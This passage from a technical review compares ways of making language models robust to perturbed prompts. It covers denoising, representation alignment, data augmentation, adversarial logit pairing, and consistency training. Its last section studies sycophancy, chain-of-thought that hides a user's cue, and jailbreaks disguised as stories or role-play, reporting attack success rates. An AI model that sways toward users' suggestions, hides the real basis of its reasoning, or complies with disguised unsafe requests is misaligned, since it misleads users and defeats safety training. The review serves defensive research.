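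Weighting the attacks equally means averaging the two percentages in brackets. Alignment then scores 33%, ensembling 39%, and self-denoising 52% for one round and 54% when repeated, while fine-tuned denoising stays at 60%. Alignment no longer ties with ensembling and is well behind even the simplest form of denoising. Neither weighting is correct in general, and for a developer who worries mainly about typing errors, the character column alone is the most relevant.

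The gaps are smaller in accuracy than in PDR. Accuracy on attacked instructions, estimated as clean accuracy times one minus the mean PDR, is roughly 70% without a defence, 73% with alignment, 74% with plain self-denoising and 75% with fine-tuned denoising.

The results also vary by model and task. On Llama 3, alignment and plain self-denoising left nearly the same PDR (0.125 and 0.122). Most of the denoising advantage came from Flan-T5, where alignment left a PDR of 0.041 and self-denoising 0.025, but the undefended PDR was only 0.059. On CoLA, alignment had the lowest PDR, at 0.052, though three denoising variants were within 0.005 of it. On QNLI, alignment removed only 16% of the damage, while one round of self-denoising removed 39%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

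Perplexity smoothing worsened the results in every column. Its objective is probably the cause, since a common word lowers perplexity whether or not it preserves the task. The limit of ten rewritten words is also high for instructions this short. The sentiment instruction quoted at the start of the report has only five words that are neither common words nor labels, so the method can rewrite all five, including those the attack left unchanged.

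### Why alignment falls behind on character edits

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that alignment and ensembling work when an attack greatly changes the instruction's meaning, and may be unsuitable for subtler damage. Using an embedding model to measure similarity of meaning, they found that word swaps changed the meaning more than character edits did. Instructions less similar to the original caused larger drops in performance, with correlations of −0.55 for word swaps and −0.70 for character edits. These correlations don't show which defence suits which kind of damage, though.

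The explanation also fits the PDRs poorly. Alignment removed nearly the same share of the damage under both attacks, 35% and 31%, while the share removed by denoising rose from 25% to 79%. A simpler explanation is that spelling errors are easy to repair. "Evaluane" has one plausible correction, and the model can detect the error. "Estimating the emotion of the given text" is made of correct English words, so a model asked to restore the original has few clues about what to change.

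Mean pooling, which dilutes changes to a few tokens, may still have limited how well alignment worked. If so, alignment should do worst against attacks that disturb the fewest tokens, but the evidence for that is weak. In the sentiment example, both attacks alter two words, and the misspelt ones probably split into more tokens. The reductions were also similar for the two attacks, which leaves little difference for pooling to explain, although it could have weakened alignment against both.

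Fine-tuned denoising was trained on the same pairs without any pooling, so it partly tests whether pooling is the problem. Compared with repeated denoising by the untrained model, it cut the PDR on word swaps from 0.125 to 0.072 but doubled the PDR on character edits, from 0.015 to 0.030. This suggests that the training data may also be a cause. Most of the attacks in AdvMix replace words, rewrite sentences or append text, so training on it may teach a model more about those changes than about typos. Training alignment with pooled and token-by-token losses on the same pairs, and then again on pairs with more typos, would test both explanations directly. Agrawal and colleagues trained only one version.

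The choice of the middle layer is a third possibility. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) estimated how typos, invisible characters and stray markup shift a prompt's last hidden state, then subtracted the estimated shift. On four question-answering, arithmetic and summarisation benchmarks, this correction recovered 69–112% of the lost performance when applied at layer 8 of Qwen3 8B. At layer 16 it recovered 56–80%, and at layer 32 it made performance worse. The paper describes these results as preliminary, and the method doesn't train the layers, so the results only suggest that an earlier layer might also suit alignment.

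### What each method costs

Alignment needs one training run and adds almost no computation to each answer. It also needs access to the model's weights, so customers of closed commercial models can't use it, while the prompt-based methods work through any text interface.

Self-denoising also takes little compute when the instruction is fixed. The 5,500 QNLI items share one instruction, so denoising it takes one extra generation in total, or at most five in the repeated version. Ensembling takes much more compute because it runs every item under all five rewrites, which makes 27,500 runs for QNLI instead of 5,500. In a chat service, each message is new and may contain its own errors, so denoising would add at least one generation to every request.

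The experiment therefore used the setting most favourable to denoising. A developer who uses one instruction thousands of times could also proofread it. The case for alignment is stronger when every input is different and delay matters, but this comparison did not cover that setting.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case against cleaning prompts first in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*. They argue that it takes extra computation and that mistakes in the cleaned prompt carry through to the answer. They instead train the model on clean and noisy prompts together, but their experiments don't include a denoising baseline.

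The methods also lowered clean accuracy, by 0.3 points for alignment, 0.1 for plain denoising and a full point for fine-tuned denoising. Fine-tuned denoising presumably lost more because it sometimes changes an instruction that has nothing wrong with it. A correction inside the model can lower clean accuracy more than alignment did here. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted the output scores of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they recovered an average of 51–66% of the accuracy lost to text perturbations, depending on the model. Accuracy on clean prompts fell by 1% for Qwen3, 13% for OLMo 3 and 16% for Llama 3.1.

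### How far the result carries

All three tasks have two possible answers, which limits how far a model's accuracy can fall before it reaches chance. The experiment does not include text generation, arithmetic or code. Llama 3 8B was released in 2024, and Flan-T5 Large, which has fewer than a billion weights, in 2022.

Model size may affect which attack lowers accuracy more, as well as how large the drops are. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy untrained Qwen2.5 models lost to the same two attack programs on five classification datasets. The 7-billion-weight model lost 6.8 points to word swaps and 3.1 to character edits, while the 72-billion-weight model lost 1.6 and 12.3. If that reversal is typical, an average over both attacks would favour denoising much more in large models than it did in Llama 3. It may not be, since the 14-billion-weight model lost similar amounts to both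 attacks (3.7 and 5.4 points).

The overlap between training and test attacks probably helped both methods that trained on AdvMix. TextFooler takes its replacements from a fixed map of near-synonyms, so the same word tends to receive the same few substitutes. A denoiser can learn to reverse those substitutions without getting better at repairing unusual wording in general. Even the untrained denoiser was given some of the attack's typical substitutions, because two of the three examples in the denoising request show "sentences" changed to "condemns" and the third shows it changed to "penalty".

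No replication of the full comparison, including alignment, had appeared by late 2026. The closest study is *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested repeated self-denoising on programming problems. It used three open coding models, with 1.3, 6.7 and 32 billion weights, and three benchmarks. Prompts were perturbed at the level of characters, words or whole paragraphs, giving 27 combinations.

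Averaged over all 27, denoising changed the share of problems solved at the first attempt by less than 0.1 points. It gained 1.1 points on character edits but lost 0.2 on word changes and 0.8 on paragraph rewrites. The largest model lost the most, 1.1 points on average. The attacks rank in the same order as in the earlier experiment, but the large gains on typos did not recur. The results include scores only on perturbed prompts, so they don't show how much the perturbations had lowered performance, and the gains may be small partly because there was little to recover.

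Rewriting is also riskier when the text contains the whole problem. Passing the prompts through a separate 480-billion-parameter model lowered scores on paragraph rewrites by 12.6 points on average. In the worst case, the smallest model's score on one benchmark fell from 46.6% to 0.2%. A drop that large suggests that the rewriting removed something essential, such as a required function name.

The same researchers had more success using denoising to produce training targets. Their method samples programs from the denoised prompt, picks the most common program structure, and rewards the model for writing similar code from the noisy prompt. It raised scores by 3 to 4 points on average for each model. Removing the denoising step reduced the gain by 2 to 3 points in the smallest model. Like alignment, this method does the repair during training, but it needs neither a clean version of the prompt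 nor a correct answer. A denoised prompt could also serve as the reference for representation alignment, though this risks training the model to match a faulty repair.

### Whether the attacks targeted the defended model

An attacker can search for damaging edits against either the original model or the defended one. The second is a harder test of the defence, and an actual attacker would use it.

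Agrawal and colleagues do not say whether they ran the search once or separately for each defence. In their formula for PDR, the attacked instruction is P(i), which depends on the instruction i and the perturbation P but not on the defence. This suggests that they ran the search once, against the undefended model, and tested every defence on the same edits, but the paper's text doesn't rule out separate searches.

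If the edits were fixed in advance, part of any improvement may come from selection. Suppose many possible edits each lower a typical model's score by 5 points, but one happens to lower the original model's score by 10. The search picks that edit. A slightly different model would lose about 5 points to it, so its PDR would halve without any gain in robustness. Any retraining could produce some of this effect. The usual control is an adapter trained on unrelated text, which would show how much improvement comes from changing the model at all, but the comparison doesn't include one.

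Denoising can benefit in the same way, because it gives the model a different instruction from the one the search selected. Changing the instruction is not enough to improve robustness, since perplexity smoothing also does this and did harm. If the search were rerun against each defense, either alignment or denoising could rank higher. An attacker facing the aligned model only has to repeat the old procedure. Against denoising, each trial edit must also survive the repair, and testing it takes an extra generation. The problem largely disappears for ordinary typing errors, because nobody chooses typos to exploit a particular model.

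### Adversarial logit pairing

Image recognition had a close relative of representation alignment in 2018, and its history shows how large the difference between a weak and a strong test can be. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, pictures with small pixel changes that an attacker has chosen to cause a mistake. The standard defence, adversarial training, adds such pictures to the training data with their correct labels. Logit pairing adds a second term:

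loss = adversarial training loss + λ × average distance between f(clean) and f(attacked)

Here f gives the logits, the scores that a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the pairing term. This method combines alignment at the last layer with a task loss. Kannan and colleagues argued that pairing would help the model learn better internal representations, because adversarial training alone doesn't teach it that an attacked picture is more similar to its own original than to another picture of the same class.

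Pairing appeared to be much more robust than adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy under attack was 27.9% with pairing and 3.9% with adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels and tried to make the model predict a particular wrong class. They took at most ten steps, each moving the pixels in the direction that would do the most harm according to the model's gradient.

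Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, kept the same limit on pixel changes but let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Their plots of the loss around individual images suggest that the short attack had failed because training sometimes made the loss surface bumpier. Adversarial images still existed, but following the gradient to them took more steps. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the models they had released and replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

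A second re-test found some benefit from logit pairing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained image models and attacked them from many random starting points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training on half clean, half adversarial images gave 7.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. Adding pairing raised this to 10.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 73.8% to 70.4%.

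They also tested a variant that needs less compute and pairs the logits of two randomly chosen clean pictures, usually from different classes. On handwritten digits, it scored 62.4% against the standard attack but only 4.1% when the attack used larger steps and 10,000 restarts. A pairing loss can therefore appear to work as a defence even when its pairs carry no information about the perturbation and so should not teach the model to ignore it.

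This failure may not recur in text. TextFooler and DeepWordBug try edits and check the model's output, so a bumpy gradient doesn't hinder them as it did the image attacks. But accuracy under any one attack is still only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst one. Finding out how much of alignment's 34% survives a stronger attack would require rerunning the edit search on the aligned Llama 3 with more trials, and doing the same for each denoising pipeline.

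## Comparison with training on perturbed examples

The usual way to prepare a model for a known kind of perturbation is data augmentation, which Agrawal and colleagues left out of their comparison. The developer perturbs some training examples, keeps their correct answers and trains as usual. If x is a clean input, x′ its perturbed version and y the right answer, the loss is:

augmentation loss = CE(x, y) + CE(x′, y)

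CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. Most methods in this section add a third term:

combined loss = CE(x, y) + CE(x′, y) + λ × d(x, x′)

Here d measures how far apart the model's outputs or hidden states are for the two versions, and λ sets the weight of this term. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) sorts such training methods into families and treats varied data as the basis of the others. Isolating the effect of the third term requires a control model trained on the same perturbed texts without that term.

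Augmentation already trains the model to give the same answer to the clean and perturbed versions of an input, so the distance term could be redundant. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on the clean input and 95% on the perturbed one. The cross-entropies are 0.01 and 0.05, so augmentation has little left to correct. The hidden states may still differ a lot, and the distance term would keep pulling them together, but this helps only if the difference would cause errors on other inputs. When the model gets the clean question wrong, augmentation trains it towards the right answer on both versions, while the distance term only makes their hidden states more alike.

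### Rotated digits and altered photographs

Researchers in image recognition tested this first. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, trained classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They rotated the pictures, removed fine texture or changed the contrast. For rotation, the classifiers trained on upright pictures and copies turned by 60 degrees, and the test added turns of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Robust accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the classifier gets every version right.

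Because a classifier can be right on every version and still represent them differently, the team also devised an invariance test:

1. Take all test pictures of one digit, say every 7, and make the five rotated versions of each.
2. For each picture in this pool, find the five whose output vectors are closest to its own. The picture itself is one of them.
3. Record the share of these five that are versions of the same original.
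4. Average over all pictures and digits.

On rotated MNIST digits, a classifier that ignores rotation scores 100%, and one that never places two versions of a 7 together scores 20%. Both scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright pictures only | 99.2 | 28.9 | 20.6 |
| Augmentation alone | 99.0 | 93.6 | 58.3 |
| Augmentation + squared distance | 99.3 | 95.1 | 65.4 |
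| + absolute distance | 99.3 | 95.2 | 66.0 |
| + cosine distance | 99.0 | 93.5 | 29.1 |
| + Kullback–Leibler divergence | 98.8 | 94.5 | 71.9 |
| + Wasserstein distance | 98.5 | 92.3 | 48.7 |
| + discriminator | 98.9 | 93.2 | 39.3 |

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one batch of outputs into the other. The discriminator is a small second classifier that learns to tell outputs for original pictures from outputs for altered ones.

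In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, augmentation raised robust accuracy by 64.7 points, and penalising the squared distance between logits added another 1.5. The penalty had a larger effect on invariance. On average, 3.3 of a picture's five nearest neighbours were versions of the same original, up from 2.9, although the scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. Cosine distance halved the invariance score and left robust accuracy unchanged, whereas it did best in Gautam and colleagues' tests on hidden states. One possible reason for the difference is that the length of a logit vector affects the classifier's confidence, and cosine distance ignores length.

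On CIFAR-10, the squared distance improved robustness at a price. Each cell gives the score with augmentation alone, then with the squared distance added.

| Change to the pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 86.3 → 82.0 | 76.5 → 79.4 | 94.1 → 100 |
| Rotation | 81.1 → 78.1 | 49.0 → 51.1 | 54.6 → 55.2 |
| Contrast | 85.2 → 86.9 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 67.5 → 71.3 |

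The loss of clean accuracy on rotation is close to the variation between runs, but the 4.3-point loss on texture is much larger. The choice of λ also favoured the distance term, because the team tried eight weights and reported the one with the highest robust accuracy, while augmentation alone has no weight to tune. Too large a weight pushes the classifier towards giving every picture the same vector. Something similar may have happened with the Kullback–Leibler divergence on MNIST textures, where accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 41 points, as it would if one run of three had fallen to chance.

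Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the term. Under five assumptions, the error rate on the worst version of each picture is very probably no more than:

clean training error + Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + a term that shrinks as the data grow

Here f is the classifier's output, xᵢ′ is the version of picture i that is hardest for the classifier, and the sum runs over the whole training set. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is informative for MNIST's 60,000 training pictures only if the average distance is below about 0.00002. The theorem therefore gives a reason to shrink the distance but doesn't estimate how much doing so would help.

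Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) conceded in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, an earlier version of the work, that plain augmentation may be enough if the only goal is accuracy in one specific setting. Their experiments support this. They also support using the consistency loss only near the output, since results were much worse when the team applied it one layer earlier.

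### Paraphrased instructions with and without an agreement loss

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two language models. They trained every variant on the same GPT-4 paraphrases with the correct answers. They varied whether they retrained all the weights or only a soft prompt, and whether they added an agreement loss on the output probabilities. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on instruction wordings that were not used in training.

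| Model and benchmark | Before | All weights | All weights + agreement | Soft prompt | Soft prompt + agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B, MMLU | 47.5 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| Flan-T5 3B, BIG-bench | 51.9 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Alpaca 7B, MMLU | 39.7 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Alpaca 7B, BIG-bench | 42.9 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 43.0 | 46.6 |

Only the soft prompt with the agreement loss raised accuracy by more than half a point in any test. It beat the untreated models by 0.4 and 1.8 points for Flan-T5 and by 2.1 and 3.7 points for Alpaca. Adding the agreement loss improved accuracy in all eight comparisons with the same variant without it, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. The gains were specific to new wordings. On BIG-bench, Alpaca's accuracy with familiar instructions barely changed, while the gap between familiar and unfamiliar instructions shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3.

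The two columns for full retraining are weak evidence about augmentation in general. Each model had only about 1,000 training items, and the paper gives a single learning rate of 0.0005 for the whole experiment, which may be too high for updating billions of weights at once. A lower rate could have turned Flan-T5's drop of 7 to 10 points into a gain, which would have made full retraining a stronger baseline for the agreement loss.

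The experiment also tests output matching, and the hidden states in Flan-T5 barely moved closer together. The team did not report the distance for the soft prompt without the agreement loss, so even that small change may come from the paraphrases alone.

### A contrastive loss on hidden states

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, applied the extra term to hidden states. They started from Alpaca, an early model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA, and trained it on 52,000 examples, each with two wordings of its instruction. The control model trained on the same data with cross-entropy alone. The full method added a contrastive loss that drew together the last token's hidden states for the two wordings. The negatives were examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer, because negatives from other tasks were already so far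 apart that they taught the model little. Using the last token worked better than averaging over all tokens, as Agrawal and colleagues do.

The test covered ten datasets with at most 300 items each, and six new instructions for each type of perturbation. The first three columns of figures are average accuracies in per cent, and the performance drop rates (PDR) are calculated from them.

| Change to the instruction | Alpaca | Control | With contrastive loss | PDR, control | PDR, contrastive |
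|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 69.2 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Character edits | 46.3 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 0.052 | 0.024 |
| Word swaps | 45.0 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 0.088 | 0.051 |
| Random characters added | 50.4 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Paraphrase | 52.7 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

The paper reports an average gain of 2.5 points over the control, but the averages in its table give 2.9. Part of this gain comes from better performance on clean instructions. With that part removed, the contrastive loss cut the relative damage from character edits by about half and from word swaps by about 40%, but did nothing for paraphrases. This is surprising, because paraphrases were the only variation in the training data. Perhaps the control had already learned what it could about paraphrases from that data, and the contrastive loss helped with changes the data did not contain.

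The loss may also have taught Alpaca more about the tasks themselves. A negative has a different answer from the example it accompanies, so pushing the two apart separates inputs whose answer is "yes" from inputs whose answer is "no", which helps the model answer correctly under any wording. The uneven gains fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognising paraphrases, but by only 1.4 on sentiment and 1.7 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Yan and colleagues suggest that grouping inputs by meaning and by grammatical correctness directly helps with the two tasks that gained most. Robustness also improved on those two tasks, where the spread in accuracy between instructions fell by about half. The paper doesn't test the pull between wordings without negatives, which would separate the two effects.

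With a small weight on the contrastive loss, the model behaved like the control, and with too large a weight its accuracy fell sharply. The team chose the weight that did best on the benchmark they report, so the 2.5 points are probably a little optimistic.

### More wordings instead of another term

A developer could also vary the training data and keep the ordinary loss. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten commercial language models write prompts for each task, kept 400 for training and set 50 aside for testing. During training, their program picks a prompt at random, uses it for a few steps and then picks another. They compared this with training on a single fixed prompt, using Llama 3 8B and five reasoning and reading datasets.

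| Prompts in training | Average accuracy | Spread across the 50 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by people | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt found by automatic search | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| 400 prompts, picked at random | 87.6% | 1.6 points |

The last row combines results from different training settings on different datasets, but the default setting alone gives 87.5%. In most cases about ten prompts were enough to get the benefit, and more brought only small gains. The training and test prompts came from the same ten language models, so the test prompts were probably closer in style to the training prompts than real users' prompts would be.

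Model developers have adopted the same idea. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes part of NVIDIA's training of Nemotron 3 Nano, in which a quarter of the prompts kept a standard wording and the rest varied in tone, order and answer format. The accuracy of early Nemotron models had varied by up to 15 points between phrasings of the same questions. With the varied prompts, this variation fell by roughly half across science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming benchmarks. This was not a controlled experiment, so other changes between versions may have contributed.

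Neither project tested an alignment term on top of its data, but both raise the standard such a term has to meet. The control in the contrastive experiment was trained on two wordings of each example, and a control trained on ten or more might have closed part of the gap.

### Perturbing the hidden states directly

Another line of work uses perturbed hidden states instead of perturbed texts. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, began by measuring hidden states in Llama 2 13B. For 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each, they compared the hidden state of each paraphrase at layer 20 with that of the original. The paraphrase that led to the worst response tended to be further from the original than paraphrases usually are from one another. Larger distances went with larger losses in response quality, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This supports the idea that distance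 predicts failure, though a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, adds a vector δ to the hidden states at one layer and alternates between two steps:

- choose δ to make ‖δ‖ as large as possible, while |loss with δ − loss without δ| ≤ ε;
- hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights to minimise the loss with δ.

The method is a form of augmentation inside the network. It needs no paraphrases, and its loss contains no distance between two versions. The limit ε replaces the requirement that a paraphrase keep the meaning, on the assumption that a change which hardly affects the probability of the right response has probably not changed the request.

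Fu and Barez compared representation alignment with augmentation and output matching, both using the same 10,000 paraphrases. They measured the win rate, which is the probability that a judge model prefers the model's response over GPT-4's response to the original request. The worst-case figure uses the phrasing with the lowest win rate for each request. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, worst | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 2 13B, worst | Llama 2 13B, average |
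|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Augmentation | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 2.50 | 13.34 |
| Output matching | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 | 1.36 | 12.99 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 4.01 | 14.08 |

The paper's summary reports worst-case gains of 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain over augmentation is 0.2 points for Llama 3, slightly negative for Mistral and 1.5 points for Llama 2. The test is too small to settle differences of this size, since it has 100 requests, and only 40 for Llama 2, where a single request is worth 2.5 points. The paper's ablation results also list the same method on Llama 3 8B at 4.98 instead of 1.99, a discrepancy larger than any worst-case difference between the training methods on that model.

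The average win rates are a little more informative because they use all the phrasings. Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing had the highest average on all three models. Output matching had a lower average than augmentation on all three, which suggests that it made responses more uniform partly by making the good ones worse.

### Where the term made no difference

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* observes that a summary of a perturbed article can look almost unchanged and still get one name or conclusion wrong. Its loss therefore concentrates on the segment of the summary whose hidden states change most. In training, the model processes the same reference summary after the clean article and after the perturbed one, and the loss compares each segment's average hidden states between the two. This is a representation alignment method, but it aligns the response rather than the prompt.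 The total loss also includes the cross-entropy and a penalty on the size of the LoRA adapter.

The results against two older consistency methods, R3F and SMART, are mixed. With Mistral 7B on medical articles, the average PDR fell to 0.075, compared with 0.124 for SMART, but the summaries of clean and perturbed articles differed more in meaning. With the much smaller T5-base, the summaries changed far less under typos, while their overlap with the reference summaries shifted by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. The paper doesn't include a model trained on perturbed articles without a consistency term, and it leaves separate tests of the segment loss and the adapter penalty to future work, so its results can't show how much either adds to training on perturbed articles alone.

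Two smaller experiments found no detectable benefit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) added a paraphrase-consistency term to augmentation for OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The term's effect was indistinguishable from zero over 250 paired trials. However, a benefit of two or three points could easily have gone undetected, because with augmentation alone, the 95% interval for the effect of a paraphrase on the success rate ran from −4 to +8 points.

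*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a small classifier to sort user requests by intent. Adding reworded copies and a penalty for inconsistent predictions changed accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9% and agreement between predictions on different versions of a request from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within the noise. The paper attributes this to the classifier's ordinary training, which already clusters examples of the same class, so the penalty has no further effect. The rewording was crude, swapping, deleting or repeating words, and may itself have done some harm.

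### What the term adds to the data

In studies with a proper control, most of the improvement usually comes from the varied training data. When the alignment term helps, it adds between a fraction of a point and about six points, and the benefit is clearest on wordings or edits that the training data doesn't include. For a developer who has correct answers and can easily generate perturbed text, augmentation is the sensible starting point. The alignment term is worth trying afterwards, with a check of accuracy on clean inputs.

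Even that estimate comes from comparisons that differ in more than the alignment loss. The loss needs both versions of an example at once, so they usually go in the same training batch, which may affect what the model learns even without the loss. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares four batch compositions: training on a single wording, shuffling all wordings together, placing every wording of an example in one batch, and using one wording per batch. None of the controls above isolates the effect of batch composition.

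A larger gap is that no study in this section tests the method of Agrawal and colleagues, which uses no correct answers and holds the model's representation of the clean input fixed. All the studies use correct answers, and most let the representations of both the clean and perturbed inputs change. The fixed reference matters when training uses no correct answers, as *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates. Its researchers first trained a model to answer questions about medical images using only a symmetric consistency loss, which holds neither version fixed. The model became almost perfectly consistent by answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. The researchers had to add a loss on the correct answers to prevent this.

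None of these studies compares label-free alignment with a frozen reference and augmentation on the same pairs. AdvMix already provides the data for such a test, since most of it consists of ordinary task texts with known answers. One could train Llama 3 8B on those pairs by alignment alone, by augmentation alone and by both together, with the same adapter and number of steps. If augmentation matched alignment, the remaining argument for alignment would be that it works without known answers.

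## Matching activations or matching answers when a prompt contains misleading cues

Representation alignment and output matching both work without known answers. Output matching trains a model to respond to a perturbed prompt as it responded to the clean one. Researchers have compared the two methods mostly on wrapped prompts, where the added text is a user's mistaken opinion or a disguise for an unsafe request.

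### Opinions and disguises as perturbations

A model might answer "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user adds that Sydney is surely right, even though the correct answer is the same. Similarly, a safety-trained model may refuse a plainly worded unsafe request, then fulfil it when it is part of a story or a role-play. In both cases, the model handles the clean version well, and the added text should not change the response. This text fits the definition of a perturbation, except that someone may have chosen it because it sways the model.

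Irpan and colleagues see a practical advantage in treating the problem this way. Developers usually correct such failures by fine-tuning on a fixed set of good responses, which can go out of date. If the developer changes its rules, the responses still follow the old ones, and if an older, weaker model wrote the responses, training on them can make the new model less capable. A model that already behaves well on clean prompts can instead write its own training responses, and the developer can regenerate them whenever the model or the rules change.

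### How BCT makes its training data

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT. They wanted to correct a specific fault: when a user suggests an answer, a model may write plausible reasoning towards it without mentioning the suggestion. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in four steps:

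1. Give the model a clean multiple-choice question and save its response, whether or not it is correct.
2. Pick one of the answer options at random and add text in which the user suggests it.
3. Pair the wrapped question with the response saved in step 1.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce that response to the wrapped question.

If y is the saved response and n is its length in tokens, the loss is:

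BCT loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

BCT uses the ordinary next-token loss, so it works through a commercial fine-tuning service, which Chua and colleagues used. ACT needs access to the model's activations.

Because step 2 picks the suggested answer at random, the suggestion is right about a quarter of the time when there are four options, so the model learns that it carries no information. If the suggestion were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user proposes. The training set held 10,000 pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with direct answers. The suggestions came in 64 paraphrases, some of them negated, and appeared at different places in the prompt. Chua and colleagues also added 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, to preserve its general ability.

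They then tested the model on 600 questions from four datasets that they had not used in training. The biased reasoning rate fell from 23% to 3%. In a control model, fine-tuned on its own responses to questions without suggestions, the rate fell to 16%, so about a third of the improvement came from the extra fine-tuning. On MMLU, BCT also reduced logically coherent biased reasoning, which a human checker would find hard to spot, from 27.2% to 15.1% of responses.

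The saved response can never mention the user's suggestion, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. BCT therefore also trains the model not to mention the suggestion, which explains why Imran and colleagues found that models mentioned a cue less often even when it still changed their answers. They trained a control model in the same way on pairs without any cue. It mentioned cues about as often as the untrained model, so the drop came from matching wrapped prompts to clean responses.

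### ACT and BCT on five Google models

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model they ran with reasoning switched off. For sycophancy, they trained on Chua and colleagues' question sets and tested on MMLU. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run with the best balance of resistance and usefulness on separate validation data. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on clean questions.

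| Model | Untreated | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised resistance to misleading cues by 10 to 15 points, and neither was consistently ahead. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, BCT raised resistance by 3.2 points and ACT by 0.7, and both methods reduced clean accuracy somewhat. The evidence that the two methods work equally well therefore comes mainly from the Gemma models.

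The suggestions in the test were always wrong, so a model that had learned to reject whatever the user proposes would score well. Irpan and colleagues describe their training suggestions as incorrect too, although Chua and colleagues had picked theirs at random. Testing with some correct suggestions would show whether the model had learned to reject them all.

Two other methods did worse on Gemini, the largest model. Fine-tuning on responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its clean accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the response to the clean prompt and lowers that of the response to the wrapped one. It was the best method on Gemma 2 2B, but it reduced Gemini's resistance to sycophancy from 86.0% to 73.0%.

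ACT and BCT differed much more clearly on disguised unsafe requests. Irpan and colleagues tested about 3,100 such requests from two collections. To detect excessive caution, they also tested 191 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, drawn from two other collections. Another copy of Gemini judged whether each response complied. Each cell below gives the percentage of unsafe requests that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered, with each figure averaged over its two collections.

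| Model | Untreated | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5 | 19.4 / 81.6 | 9.5 / 79.8 |
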